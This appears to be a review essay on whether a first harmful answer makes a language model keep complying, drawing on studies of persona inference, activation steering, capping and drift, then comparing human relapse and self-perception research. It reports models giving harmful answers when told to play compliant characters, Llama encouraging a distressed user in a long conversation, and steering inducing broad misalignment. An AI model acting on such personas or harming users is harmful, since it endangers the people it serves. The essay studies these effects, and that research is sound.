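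Telling a model that it wrote a text has had mixed effects. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a short argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned their correct answers more often, by 7.1 points on average, when the prompt included a note that they had written the argument in an earlier session. The increase ranged from half a point for Llama-3.1-8B, which abandoned its correct answers almost every time even without the note, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison version named no author, so naming any author might have caused some of the increase.

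Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that such a label had little effect on how models judged an action's safety or correctness. Models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own earlier turn, and most lenient when they had actually produced it. The models had not produced the assistant histories that Liu and colleagues used, because the researchers wrote those turns into the conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models disown earlier assistant turns they did not produce. A harmful answer that a model generates itself might therefore affect its later behaviour more than the same words inserted as an assistant turn.

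## Whether character carries over to unrelated matters

The harmful answers in these experiments stayed in the context, whoever wrote them, so the model could imitate them. Gemini's advice about loneliness was reckless in much the same way as the financial advice it had just read, so pattern continuation could explain it as imitating the tone. Character inference makes the bolder prediction that if two kinds of speaker differ slightly on some harmless subject, the model should be able to tell from answers on that subject alone which of them is speaking, and should then respond to a safety question as that speaker would. Simple pattern continuation predicts no effect here, because the context contains no harmful text and shares neither topic nor tone with the safety question.

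### Answers to nonsense questions

Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested this prediction by asking a model nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" Radmard first instructed the model to adopt either a persona that gave dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, or one that behaved well. After the model had answered some questions in which safety mattered, Radmard asked the nonsense questions and recorded the log-odds of a yes. These log-odds were a good but imperfect indicator of which persona the model had been told to adopt.

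For each area, Radmard then picked the nonsense questions that best separated the two personas and paired each question with the answer each persona favoured more than the other did. If both would usually say no but the dangerous persona would say it less firmly, "yes" counted as the dangerous persona's answer. This produced two lists with the same questions and opposite answers.

Finally, Radmard put one of the lists into a new conversation, without any persona instruction or dangerous advice, and followed it with a safety question. The measure was how probable the model now found safe and dangerous answers that the two personas had written earlier:

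score = [log P(safe) − log P(dangerous)] after the chosen answers − [log P(safe) − log P(dangerous)] after random answers

The random answers were yeses and noes to the same questions in the same order. A negative score means the chosen answers made dangerous advice relatively more probable than the random answers did.

In most cases, the dangerous persona's answers lowered the score. With Mistral Small 24B, they lowered it in every area, including those where the persona had not given bad advice, and the effect was largest for advice about sport. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected all the areas, and the score for financial advice hardly changed, even with answers collected after financial advice.

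A one-word answer carries little information about the speaker, but many together can carry a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous speaker would say yes to each nonsense question 55% of the time and a safe one 45%. Each yes multiplies the odds that the speaker is dangerous by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. If the probability that the speaker is dangerous starts at 1%, ten independent yeses raise it to 7% and twenty raise it to 36%.

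Feng and Radmard (2025), in a short post on the same study, stress that only the yeses and noes differ between the lists. This matters because a model can pick up traits from apparently meaningless text during training, perhaps because certain unrelated words have become linked inside it. Since both lists contain the same questions, such links between words in the questions and dangerous advice can't explain a difference between the lists. Even with random answers as a control, though, a run of yeses might simply have made the model more agreeable if the dangerous persona said yes more often overall.

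One variation comes close to a real breach because nothing in the context explained why the model had given dangerous advice. Radmard removed the persona instruction before asking the nonsense questions but left the advice in the conversation. With Mistral, the answers collected this way reversed the effect, making safe advice more probable in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that the unexplained advice may have put the model into a "defensive" persona. The model would then still be inferring its character from the advice, but the inference would make further compliance less likely. With Llama, removing the instruction did not cause the same reversal, and the answers collected after advice about sport had an even stronger effect on later questions about sport.

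So the study is good evidence that models can infer something about a speaker from behaviour unrelated to harm, but weak evidence that this explains continued compliance. Radmard chose questions that separate the personas well, and the questions in an ordinary conversation aren't selected that way. A dangerous answer can also become more likely but remain too unlikely for the model ever to give. Both models are small, and Radmard's summary gives the directions of the effects but not their sizes.

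### A hundred harmful answers

A long record of harmful answers should be much stronger evidence of character than a few yes answers about teaspoons. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put 100 medical questions and answers into a conversation as if the model, Qwen3.5-9B, had given the answers itself. The answers were all subtly harmful in one version and all correct in another. Kaplan then asked whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed.

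The share of well-behaved answers differed by less than one percentage point between the two versions, and the margin of error allows a difference of at most about 2.5 points either way. Qwen also gave no harmful answers to new questions on medicine, the original subject, although after the harmful examples it left 46 of 240 unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. After the correct examples, it answered them all. On Kaplan's questions, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 75% of cases after harmful examples and 39% after correct ones. The harmful examples clearly affected the model's reasoning, but they didn't produce the careless or selfish assistant that character inference would suggest.

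Kaplan tested the 100 examples in the conversation only with reasoning on, so it could have missed a change in the model's answers about resources and influence. When Kaplan trained the same model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, those answers hardly changed as long as the model reasoned first. With reasoning off, they were well-behaved 30 percentage points less often than those of a model trained only on correct advice. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. The model also hadn't written the answers in the 100 examples itself, which may have weakened their effect.

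### Measuring a persona inside a model

A model's persona can change without the change showing in its answers, so some researchers look for it in the model's activations. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for a trait, researchers average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't.

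To measure the trait in a new answer, they calculate how far its activations extend along this direction. To compute this projection, they scale the direction to length one, multiply the two lists number by number, and add up the results. They can also change the model's behaviour by adding some of the direction to its activations, which they call steering, or by removing the part of the activations that lies along it.

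In 2025, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations, to track traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Like the work on context examples that Marks and colleagues cite, this lets researchers compare changes in character without relying on what a model writes.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a broader direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and answer 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations for each role. The largest difference between roles was similar in all three models, running from fantastical characters at one end to professional, helpful ones at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the helpful end. Lu and colleagues subtracted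 the average of the other roles from the Assistant's average and called the result the *Assistant Axis*.

They then used it to limit how far a model could move from the Assistant. Their method, *activation capping*, leaves the activations alone when the projection is above a chosen minimum and raises it to the minimum when it is below:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis and τ is the minimum projection of h onto v. For example, if h is (3, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 4, the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 1.4 too low. Capping adds 1.4 times the axis to h, giving (3.84, 2.12), whose projection is 4.

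Lu and colleagues tested capping on harmful requests that came with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time with such an instruction and at most 4.5% of the time when given the request alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models they tried it on, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

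### How the persona moves during a conversation

Lu and colleagues also followed the projection through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually talked about leaving the world behind, which Llama encouraged. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama's reply treated them as signs of serious distress.

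Drift of this kind happened without any request to break a rule, so a model can move away from the Assistant without first giving a harmful answer. The user's latest message may matter more. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of that message alone accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before.

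If that is right, an inferred persona doesn't persist much on its own, and a model stays far from the Assistant because the user keeps sending messages that lead it there. However, the messages in one conversation usually resemble each other. If the latest message is about the user's loneliness, the earlier messages and answers probably were too, so predicting the model's position from the latest message doesn't separate that message's influence from theirs. To separate them, Lu and colleagues would have needed to give different conversations the same final message.

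Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from the Assistant predicts harm at the next turn. They told the model to play one of 275 roles, asked it a harmless question, and recorded its position on the axis as it answered. They then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52, which leave most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures departure from the usual persona, and a model can depart from it without becoming malicious.

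The instruction to play a demon could also explain the correlation. It came before both answers and could have produced the demonic tone of the first and the harm in the second, even if the first had no influence on the second. The first answer was also to a harmless question, so it was not a breach. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far a breach itself moves a model along the axis.

### Whether the shift causes the next harmful answer

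If researchers found that a first harmful answer moves a model away from the Assistant persona and that the model then complies more often, the movement could cause the extra compliance, as character inference predicts. Alternatively, the harmful text could make more such text likely through the attention heads that continue patterns, and move the model away from the persona as a side effect.

Lu and colleagues' capping does change the answers, but in the replayed conversations they capped every turn, which also made the model's earlier answers milder. The improvement at the end could have come from a steadier persona, from the milder answers in the context, or from both. To show that a breach has its effect through the persona shift, researchers would have to block the shift while leaving the breach in place.

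Armstrong came closest to such a test in his work on yes-or-no questions, where he kept the first answer in place and removed the direction that carried most of its influence. In the 19 models with chat training, at least three-quarters of the influence remained when he removed a random direction instead. But the direction that carried the influence separates a yes from a no rather than one character from another. The two questions in each pair also concerned the same thing, and nothing harmful was involved.

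*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested the effect of adding a direction rather than removing one. The researchers took the difference in a model's activations before and after narrow training and added it to the original model, which then behaved badly on unrelated tasks. This shows that such a shift is enough to cause broad misbehaviour, but not that a breach produces the shift or that later compliance depends on it. Liu and colleagues could not control misaligned replies with the direction that tracked the effect they studied.

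The readings can also mislead. Kaplan used directions for seven traits to compare models trained on harmful and correct medical advice. The power-seeking reading rose with the share of harmful advice, as expected. But training on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as much as adding harmful advice did, without making the model's behaviour worse. A raised reading after a harmful answer would therefore need to be compared with the reading after a harmless answer of the same length.

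The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. By the end, false answers to questions about the model's own nature scored as true and true ones as false, while answers about basic science were still separated correctly. In a simpler test, a direction for ethics reversed after the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. A researcher who saw this reversal after a harmful answer might wrongly conclude that the model had become immoral.

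Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role the conversation suggests. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had much less effect, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that presentation matters. But a script written by another model changed the representations in much the same way as a conversation Gemma had produced itself. If the model is inferring a character, this doesn't seem to require self-attribution.

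### Personas that fade

Users can also assign a persona openly and see how long it lasts. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue ran for just over 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in others, the user asked for ordinary things such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, from no history to the full length, and asked separate test questions at each.

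Over the course of the dialogues, the personas' knowledge, style and personality became less like those of the characters and more like those of the same model without a persona. This happened faster when the user asked for practical help. By the end, the researchers' software found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the ordinary model's. Larger models maintained their characters better, but even the largest lost some of them. Every dialogue was well within the length the models could handle, so the change was not simply due to a lack of room for text.

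The models' safety changed with the persona. Models playing a character at first answered more unsafe questions than models without one, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing pain with no earlier dialogue but refused it after 102 rounds. The return to normal was incomplete, since the interviewed characters also became more likely to refuse harmless questions.

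Fading is hard to explain with simple versions of either account. After a hundred rounds of interview, the context contains a hundred answers from a vampire, so pattern continuation predicts more vampire answers and character inference predicts growing confidence that the speaker is a vampire. The faster fading in practical conversations is easier to explain. A shortbread recipe reads much the same whoever writes it, so the context fills up with text typical of an ordinary assistant. Pattern continuation therefore predicts a return to ordinary answers, and character inference does too if each plain recipe counts as evidence that the speaker is the Assistant.

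*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds and suggested that this happens because the opening instruction receives less attention as the conversation grows. Pattern continuation easily accounts for this loss of influence, since it gives recent text the most weight. Under Bayes' rule, however, evidence about a speaker's character doesn't weaken with age, so character inference can explain the drift only if models infer character mainly from recent text or if training keeps pulling them back to the Assistant.

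If a persona inferred from a breach fades in the same way, harmless conversation should gradually restore refusals, even with the harmful answer still in the context. Lu and colleagues describe one conversation in which this seems to have happened. They told Qwen to play someone who trades in illegal financial information, and at first it consistently gave unethical answers. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. That request was about a different crime, so Qwen might have refused it more often anyway. A fair test would be to ask the same harmful question after different numbers of harmless turns.

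In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated, by contrast, safety was still declining after dozens of answers. But their simulated user kept pursuing the harmful goal, and every harmful answer stayed in the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used harmless dialogues and asked each unsafe question in a separate copy, so the answers never accumulated. The difference suggests that compliance persists only with continued pressure or new harmful answers. It gives little support to the idea that one breach determines the assistant's character for the rest of a conversation.

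## How one lapse becomes a relapse in people

People who break a resolution may also return to it or abandon it. Addiction psychologists call the first drink or cigarette after quitting a *lapse*, and a return to the old pattern of use a *relapse*. According to *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* (Kirchner, 2008), about 85–95% of smokers who lapse eventually relapse.

That figure alone doesn't show that the first cigarette makes relapse more likely. The link could be spurious in Heckman's sense, since heavily addicted smokers are more likely both to lapse and to relapse. If the lapse does raise the risk, it could do so through what people conclude from it, the substance's effects on their bodies, or habit.

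### From one drink to giving up

Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon described the first possibility in their 1985 book on preventing relapse and called it the *abstinence violation effect*. Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, define it as the self-blame, guilt and loss of perceived control that people often feel after breaking a rule they set for themselves. The effect has four parts, which can occur separately.

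Suppose a man who has given up drinking accepts a glass of wine at a wedding. Afterwards he looks for the reason, which psychologists call making an *attribution*. He might blame a lack of willpower, which is an internal cause (it lies in him), stable (it will still be true next month) and global (it affects the rest of his life). Or he might blame his uncle for refilling his glass, which is external, temporary and limited to one evening. According to the theory, the first kind of explanation makes relapse more likely, especially if he thinks he can't control the cause.

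The second part is a feeling of guilt, shame and hopelessness, which Marlatt and Witkiewitz trace to the gap between the man's identity as someone who doesn't drink and what he has just done. Guilt alone can lead to more drinking, because he may drink to escape it, as Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt (1999) point out in *Relapse Prevention*.

The third part is *self-efficacy*, his confidence that he can refuse the next glass. According to *Beyond prevention* (2021), this confidence is thought to fall when people can't find a plausible outside explanation for a failure and take it as a sign that they are incapable, which weakens their next attempt at self-control.

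The last part is the decision to give up. If the man believes he will never be able to stop, he has little reason to turn down a second glass. Larimer and colleagues contrast him with someone who blames the lapse on being unprepared for a particular situation. That person also accepts some responsibility, but for lacking a skill that can be learned.

The theory doesn't predict this result after every lapse. Kirchner stresses that a first lapse may provoke only a weak reaction, but that reactions should grow stronger with each further lapse, so that lapses and self-blame increase each other.

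### Craving and habit

A smoker could also relapse without drawing any conclusion about herself. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* offers a purely physical explanation. On this theory, regular smoking makes the brain adapt to nicotine in ways that produce craving when the nicotine is gone. During a long abstinence, the brain develops further adaptations that suppress the craving. A single cigarette also suppresses craving, so the brain corrects the excess suppression by undoing the newer adaptations. Once the nicotine wears off, nothing suppresses the original craving, which may be almost as bad as when the smoker first quit.

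Shadel and colleagues tested whether a lapse causes relapse by assigning lapses at random. In *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011), 63 people who had gone 48 hours without smoking either smoked two cigarettes of their favourite brand over half an hour or waited that long without smoking. Those who smoked relapsed faster, with a hazard ratio of 2.12, meaning that at any given time, a participant who had not yet relapsed was about twice as likely to do so if they had smoked the two cigarettes.

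Because participants were randomly assigned, this is true state dependence. The researchers had told them to smoke, which gave them an obvious external explanation for their lapse. The abstinence violation effect should therefore have been weak, yet the lapse still did harm. Craving is the natural explanation, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of nicotine from that of the familiar act of smoking. Some theories of addiction hold that a small dose can trigger a practised routine of drug use without a conscious decision. Similarly, a smoker can light up after coffee out of old habit, without drawing any conclusion about her own character.

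### The milkshake experiments

Food offers a cleaner test in one respect, because a milkshake should reduce hunger. Herman and Mack (1975), in *Restrained and unrestrained eating*, divided people of normal weight by how much they usually restrained their eating. Participants drank no milkshake, one or two, and then tasted and rated ice cream, eating as much of it as they liked. According to Lowe (2017), in *Herman and Polivy's Restrained Eating Model*, the unrestrained eaters ate about 47% less ice cream after milkshakes than without them, while the restrained eaters ate about 66% more.

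Herman and Mack thought that restrained eaters are always somewhat deprived because they keep their weight below its natural level, and that the milkshake releases this existing hunger. But overeating after the milkshake also looks like giving up after a broken rule, since a dieter who thinks today's diet is already ruined has nothing to lose by eating more.

Another reason self-blame is an unlikely cause is that the experimenters told the participants to drink the milkshakes, which gave them as good an excuse as Shadel's smokers had. If they gave up on their diets, it was probably because the day's limit was already broken, regardless of who was responsible. If so, people can decide to give up without the self-blame that is supposed to lead to that decision. *Overeating in Restrained and Unrestrained Eaters* (2020) notes that alcohol, distraction, or just the sight or smell of tempting food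 can also make restrained eaters abandon their diets before they have eaten anything to feel guilty about.

Mills and Palandra (2008), in *Perceived caloric content of a preload and disinhibition among restrained eaters*, gave people milkshakes with the same number of calories but described them as either high or low in calories. Restrained eaters ate more afterwards in both cases, with no significant difference between the two. The shake described as high in calories made participants more anxious, but their anxiety did not predict how much they ate. Distress therefore seems not to matter, but the belief that a rule has been broken still could, because even a "low-calorie" milkshake may count as forbidden food.

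The effect may also depend on how researchers define a dieter. Many people who score high on restraint are not currently on a diet. Lowe (1995), in *Restrained eating and dieting*, tested people who were dieting and found that they ate less, rather than more, after a high-calorie milkshake. This is a problem for the theory, because people on a diet have the clearest rule to break.

### Dieters outside the laboratory

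Tomiyama, Moskovich and colleagues (2009), in *Consumption After a Diet Violation*, doubted that dieters behave in daily life as they do at an ice-cream tasting. In their first study, they paged female students every waking hour for two days and asked whether they had eaten and whether they had broken their usual diet. They hid the diet question among a dozen others. The 118 women who answered often enough completed 2,834 entries and reported breaking their diets in a fifth of them.

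A violation did not make eating in the next hour noticeably more likely. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.41, where 1 means no difference. The result was no different for the most restrained eaters. Unlike the milkshakes, these violations were the women's own doing, so the women had more reason to blame themselves. However, the women decided what counted as a violation, and one biscuit may have been too little to set off the effect.

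The second study therefore used a milkshake. Eighty-four women with at least average restraint recorded everything they ate for eight days. On the seventh day, 50 of them drank a milkshake of the traditional size in what they believed was an unrelated experiment on taste and memory. Including the milkshake, they reported eating 1,410 kilocalories that day, compared with 1,497 on their other days. The women who did not drink a milkshake reported 1,400 on the seventh day. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the women who drank the milkshake made up for it by eating less later.

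The study was too small to rule out a modest binge, because daily intake varied so much between women that the margin of error on the 10-kilocalorie difference is roughly 300 kilocalories either way. The women also chose whether to take part in the second experiment, though the two groups had similar restraint scores. But an effect as large as the one in Herman and Mack's experiment would have shown up, since Tomiyama and colleagues calculate that it was about four times the size their own comparison could reliably detect. They suggest that dieters in the laboratory had to start eating ice cream straight after the milkshake, whereas at home they could leave the kitchen.

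*A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* describes two studies of daily life in which people on weight-loss diets reported more guilt, worry and sense of failure, and less optimism about their diets, during lapses than at random moments. However, a dieter can feel like a failure without eating more.

### What smokers feel after each cigarette

Research on smokers comes closest to testing the whole chain. Curry, Marlatt and Gordon (1987) asked people who had tried to quit to name the main cause of their first cigarette. They used seven-point scales to rate how far the cause lay in themselves, whether it would be present again in similar circumstances, and whether it affected other areas of their lives. Participants who had gone back to smoking rated their causes as more internal, stable and global than those who had slipped and then stopped again.

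This is what the theory predicts, but the participants already knew how their attempts had ended. Someone who has relapsed may conclude afterwards that she was too weak to quit. Kirchner makes this criticism of nearly all the earlier research, and it applies equally to memories of guilt and lost confidence.

Saul Shiffman and others at the University of Pittsburgh avoided the problem by giving quitters palm-top computers to record each lapse within minutes. *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* (Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues, 1997) analysed the first lapses of 105 people. Their mood worsened, their confidence fell, and they felt guilty and discouraged, so the reaction is real. But it was no stronger in people who had smoked more or had abstained for longer, although longer abstinence should widen the gap between how people see themselves and what they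 did.

The causes people gave for their lapse also did not have the expected effect. People who attributed it to something they could control felt worse and guiltier, but the attributions otherwise made no difference to mood or confidence. The guilt makes sense, since people feel guilty about what they could have avoided, but it fits badly with a theory in which believing the cause is uncontrollable produces both the guilt and the giving up.

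In *Progression from a smoking lapse to relapse* (1996), the same group followed 133 people after their first lapse to see whether this reaction led to relapse. Self-blame, guilt and loss of confidence did not predict who went on to relapse. The one exception was that people who wanted to give up trying to quit had their second lapse sooner. People also relapsed faster if stress or mood had triggered the first lapse, and more slowly if they had lapsed while eating or drinking alcohol.

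Kirchner, also at Pittsburgh, suspected that a single lapse provided too little information. He studied 203 smokers who quit for at least a day during a nicotine patch trial and then lapsed at least once. Before quitting, they had smoked an average of about 25 cigarettes a day. For six weeks after the quit date, they recorded every lapse and rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence, guilt, mood, wish to give up and how much they felt the slip was their own fault. Kirchner defined relapse as smoking five cigarettes a day for three days in a row.

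Reactions to the first lapse were again unrelated to whether people ultimately relapsed, but reactions to both the first and later lapses were related to how soon the next lapse came. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means the next lapse tended to come later.

| Reaction | Theory predicts | Result | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confidence after the first lapse | Slower | Slower | 0.93 |
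| More confidence after a later lapse | Slower | Slower | 0.95 |
| More self-blame after a later lapse | Faster | Slightly slower | 0.99 |
| Guilt rising from lapse to lapse | Faster | Slower | 0.96 |
| Mood worsening from lapse to lapse | Faster | Faster | 1.05 |

If the ratios apply to each point on the scale, as is usual, someone whose confidence after the first lapse was five points higher would lapse again at a rate about 30% lower. The theory is right about confidence and, less certainly, about mood, but wrong about guilt and blame, which were associated with slower progress to the next cigarette. Perhaps people who feel guilty still care about quitting and think they could have done better. The question about fault doesn't distinguish them from people who blame a permanent flaw, so the result is not a clean test of internal, stable and global attribution.

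Even the link between low confidence and later lapses may not be causal. A smoker with strong cravings may rate her confidence low because she knows she will probably smoke again soon. To test whether low confidence causes the next lapse, researchers would have to change it, for instance by persuading some smokers that a lapse reveals little about them.

Relapse prevention, the treatment that grew out of Marlatt's work, teaches clients not to see a lapse as a failure or a lack of willpower. Marlatt and Witkiewitz report that a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 9,504 participants found that the treatment reduced substance use, though less for smoking than for alcohol. But the treatment also teaches clients to recognise risky situations and cope with stress, so the reduction may not come from changing how they see a lapse.

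### What people conclude from their own acts

The abstinence violation effect depends on people learning something about themselves from what they have done. Social psychologists have two main theories of how this happens.

Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, set out most fully in 1972, holds that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing their behaviour and its circumstances. When their inner feelings are weak or unclear, they infer their attitudes much as an outside observer would. Someone who wonders whether he likes brown bread may reason that he must, because he is always eating it. This inference involves no discomfort. A quitter who finds herself smoking might likewise conclude that she is still a smoker.

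Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that a person with two conflicting beliefs, such as "I have quit" and "I have just smoked", feels tension and tries to reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Since she can't undo the cigarette, she may drop her resolution to quit. Marlatt compared the reaction to a lapse with dissonance. She could equally reduce the tension by blaming the party or throwing away the rest of the packet, so the theory doesn't imply that a lapse must end the attempt to quit.

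The classic experiment fits both theories. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do tedious tasks and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those who had not lied at −0.45. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, but that students who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable and came to believe the lie. Bem argued that the students judged their own attitudes as a stranger would, concluding that someone who praises a task for only $1 probably likes it. When Bem described the situation to other people and asked them to guess a student's attitude, their guesses followed the same pattern.

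Later experiments tested whether the discomfort matters. Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave students a placebo before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students who had freely agreed to write it usually moved towards the view they had defended, but not if they had been told that the pill would make them tense. They could then blame the pill for their discomfort, so they had no need to change their minds. Self-perception theory doesn't predict this, because an observer's reading of the essay doesn't depend on how tense the writer feels.

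Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) found support for both dissonance and self-perception theory. When students defended a position they found unacceptable, giving them something else to blame for their discomfort kept their views from changing. When the position was only a little more extreme than their own, their views changed anyway. Dissonance therefore seems to better explain acts that clash with a firm commitment, such as smoking a cigarette after quitting, while self-perception seems to better explain acts that don't.

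Free choice matters to both theories, but for different reasons. For Bem, an observer can learn almost nothing about a person from an act performed under orders. For Festinger, the orders justify the act, so there is little conflict to resolve. The abstinence violation effect also requires free choice, since a forced act has an external cause. All three depend on whether people believe they had a choice. In many of these experiments, the researchers told one group that taking part was entirely up to them, but arranged the situation so that nearly everyone would agree.

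The evidence for this is weaker than textbooks suggest. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants. People who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes more than people who wrote about something neutral, but being given a choice made no reliable difference. Either the standard way of creating a sense of choice no longer works well, or choice matters less than both theories predict.

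### One yes and then another

The closest human case of compliance leading to more compliance is what salespeople call getting a *foot in the door*, which is unrelated to addiction. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published experiments on it in 1966. They telephoned women in California and asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. About 22% of the women who had not been contacted before agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Among women who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, the rate was only 33%.

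In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving on the front lawn. About 17% of householders agreed with no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. About 47% agreed among those who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful, a different cause and a different kind of help. A different person made the second request, so the householders were not just obliging the same person again.

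Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This explanation is close to self-perception theory, and the effect's spread from a petition about litter to a sign about driving supports it. But they didn't measure how people saw themselves, and the effect has proved far less dependable than their results imply. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the many later studies and found a small average effect, with nearly half the studies finding no effect or the opposite one.

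People must also have been free to refuse the first request, or they would learn nothing about themselves from agreeing to it. In other respects, the foot-in-the-door effect is very different from the abstinence violation effect. The householders had not broken any rule, had no reason to feel guilty, and were not giving up on anything when they agreed to the second request.

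## Whether apparent choice matters to a model, and how far the human likeness goes

In theory, people learn more about themselves from acts they freely choose. If a language model also draws conclusions about itself from its earlier answers, those answers should affect it more when it appears to have chosen them. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using essays about Vladimir Putin instead of harmful requests.

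### Essays for and against Putin

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated subject, the normal distribution in statistics. The prompt told the model it could choose which kind to write, but that the researchers already had more of one kind and needed the other. They then announced an unrelated task, asked the model to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions", and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

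A positive essay still raised the ratings by a *d* of 2.2 compared with the unrelated essay, and a negative one lowered them by 1.8. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Lehr and colleagues note that experiments on people don't produce effects of this size. But these groups contain repeated runs of one model, so their ratings probably vary much less than those of a group of people with different opinions of Putin. A smaller spread makes *d* larger for the same change in opinion.

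The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered an apparent choice, and the other half demanded the essay. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the study's average, and each *d* compares an essay about Putin with the unrelated essay.

| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, choice | *d*, no choice | *d*, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
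| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Choice increased the shift in ratings by about a third for both kinds of essay, from 0.95 to 1.24 for positive essays and from 0.81 to 1.09 for negative ones, measured from the unrelated essay in the same version. Directly comparing ratings with and without choice gives a much larger difference for positive essays (*d* = 0.98) than for negative ones (*d* = 0.25), and the difference for negative essays was not quite significant in an analysis that used only the model's numerical ratings and ignored its written comments. But ratings after the unrelated essay were also slightly higher with the choice prompt, so the direct comparison exaggerates the rise after positive essays and hides part of the drop after negative ones.

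About three-quarters of the shift therefore did not depend on choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is atypical of people, who in the classic experiments changed their minds little or not at all when ordered to write. In the recent replication in 39 laboratories, however, choice made no reliable difference, so GPT-4o matched the classic results on the effect of choice more closely than those participants did.

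An obvious difference in essay quality does not explain the effect of choice. The model might have written better essays when it had a choice and then found them more persuasive, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect, though four ratings could miss some differences, such as how personal an essay sounds.

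### The choice or the wording

Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be what they call a context window effect, in which praise for Putin early in a conversation makes later praise more likely. They argue that this effect should not depend on choice, because the praise is in the context whether or not the model chose to write it. Since choice did make a difference, they conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human self. They don't claim that it is conscious or has free will, and they think it most likely mimics a human tendency.

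Their argument leaves out the prompt, which is also part of the context and differs between the two versions. One is a plain demand, and the other is an offer with a reason and an appeal for help. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) describes the model's position as moving when the researchers "politely asked" for an essay. Politeness or the stated reason could have affected the ratings. The higher ratings after the unrelated essay may reflect this, since an essay about statistics gave the model no opinion of Putin to be consistent with. However, that difference is small enough to be chance.

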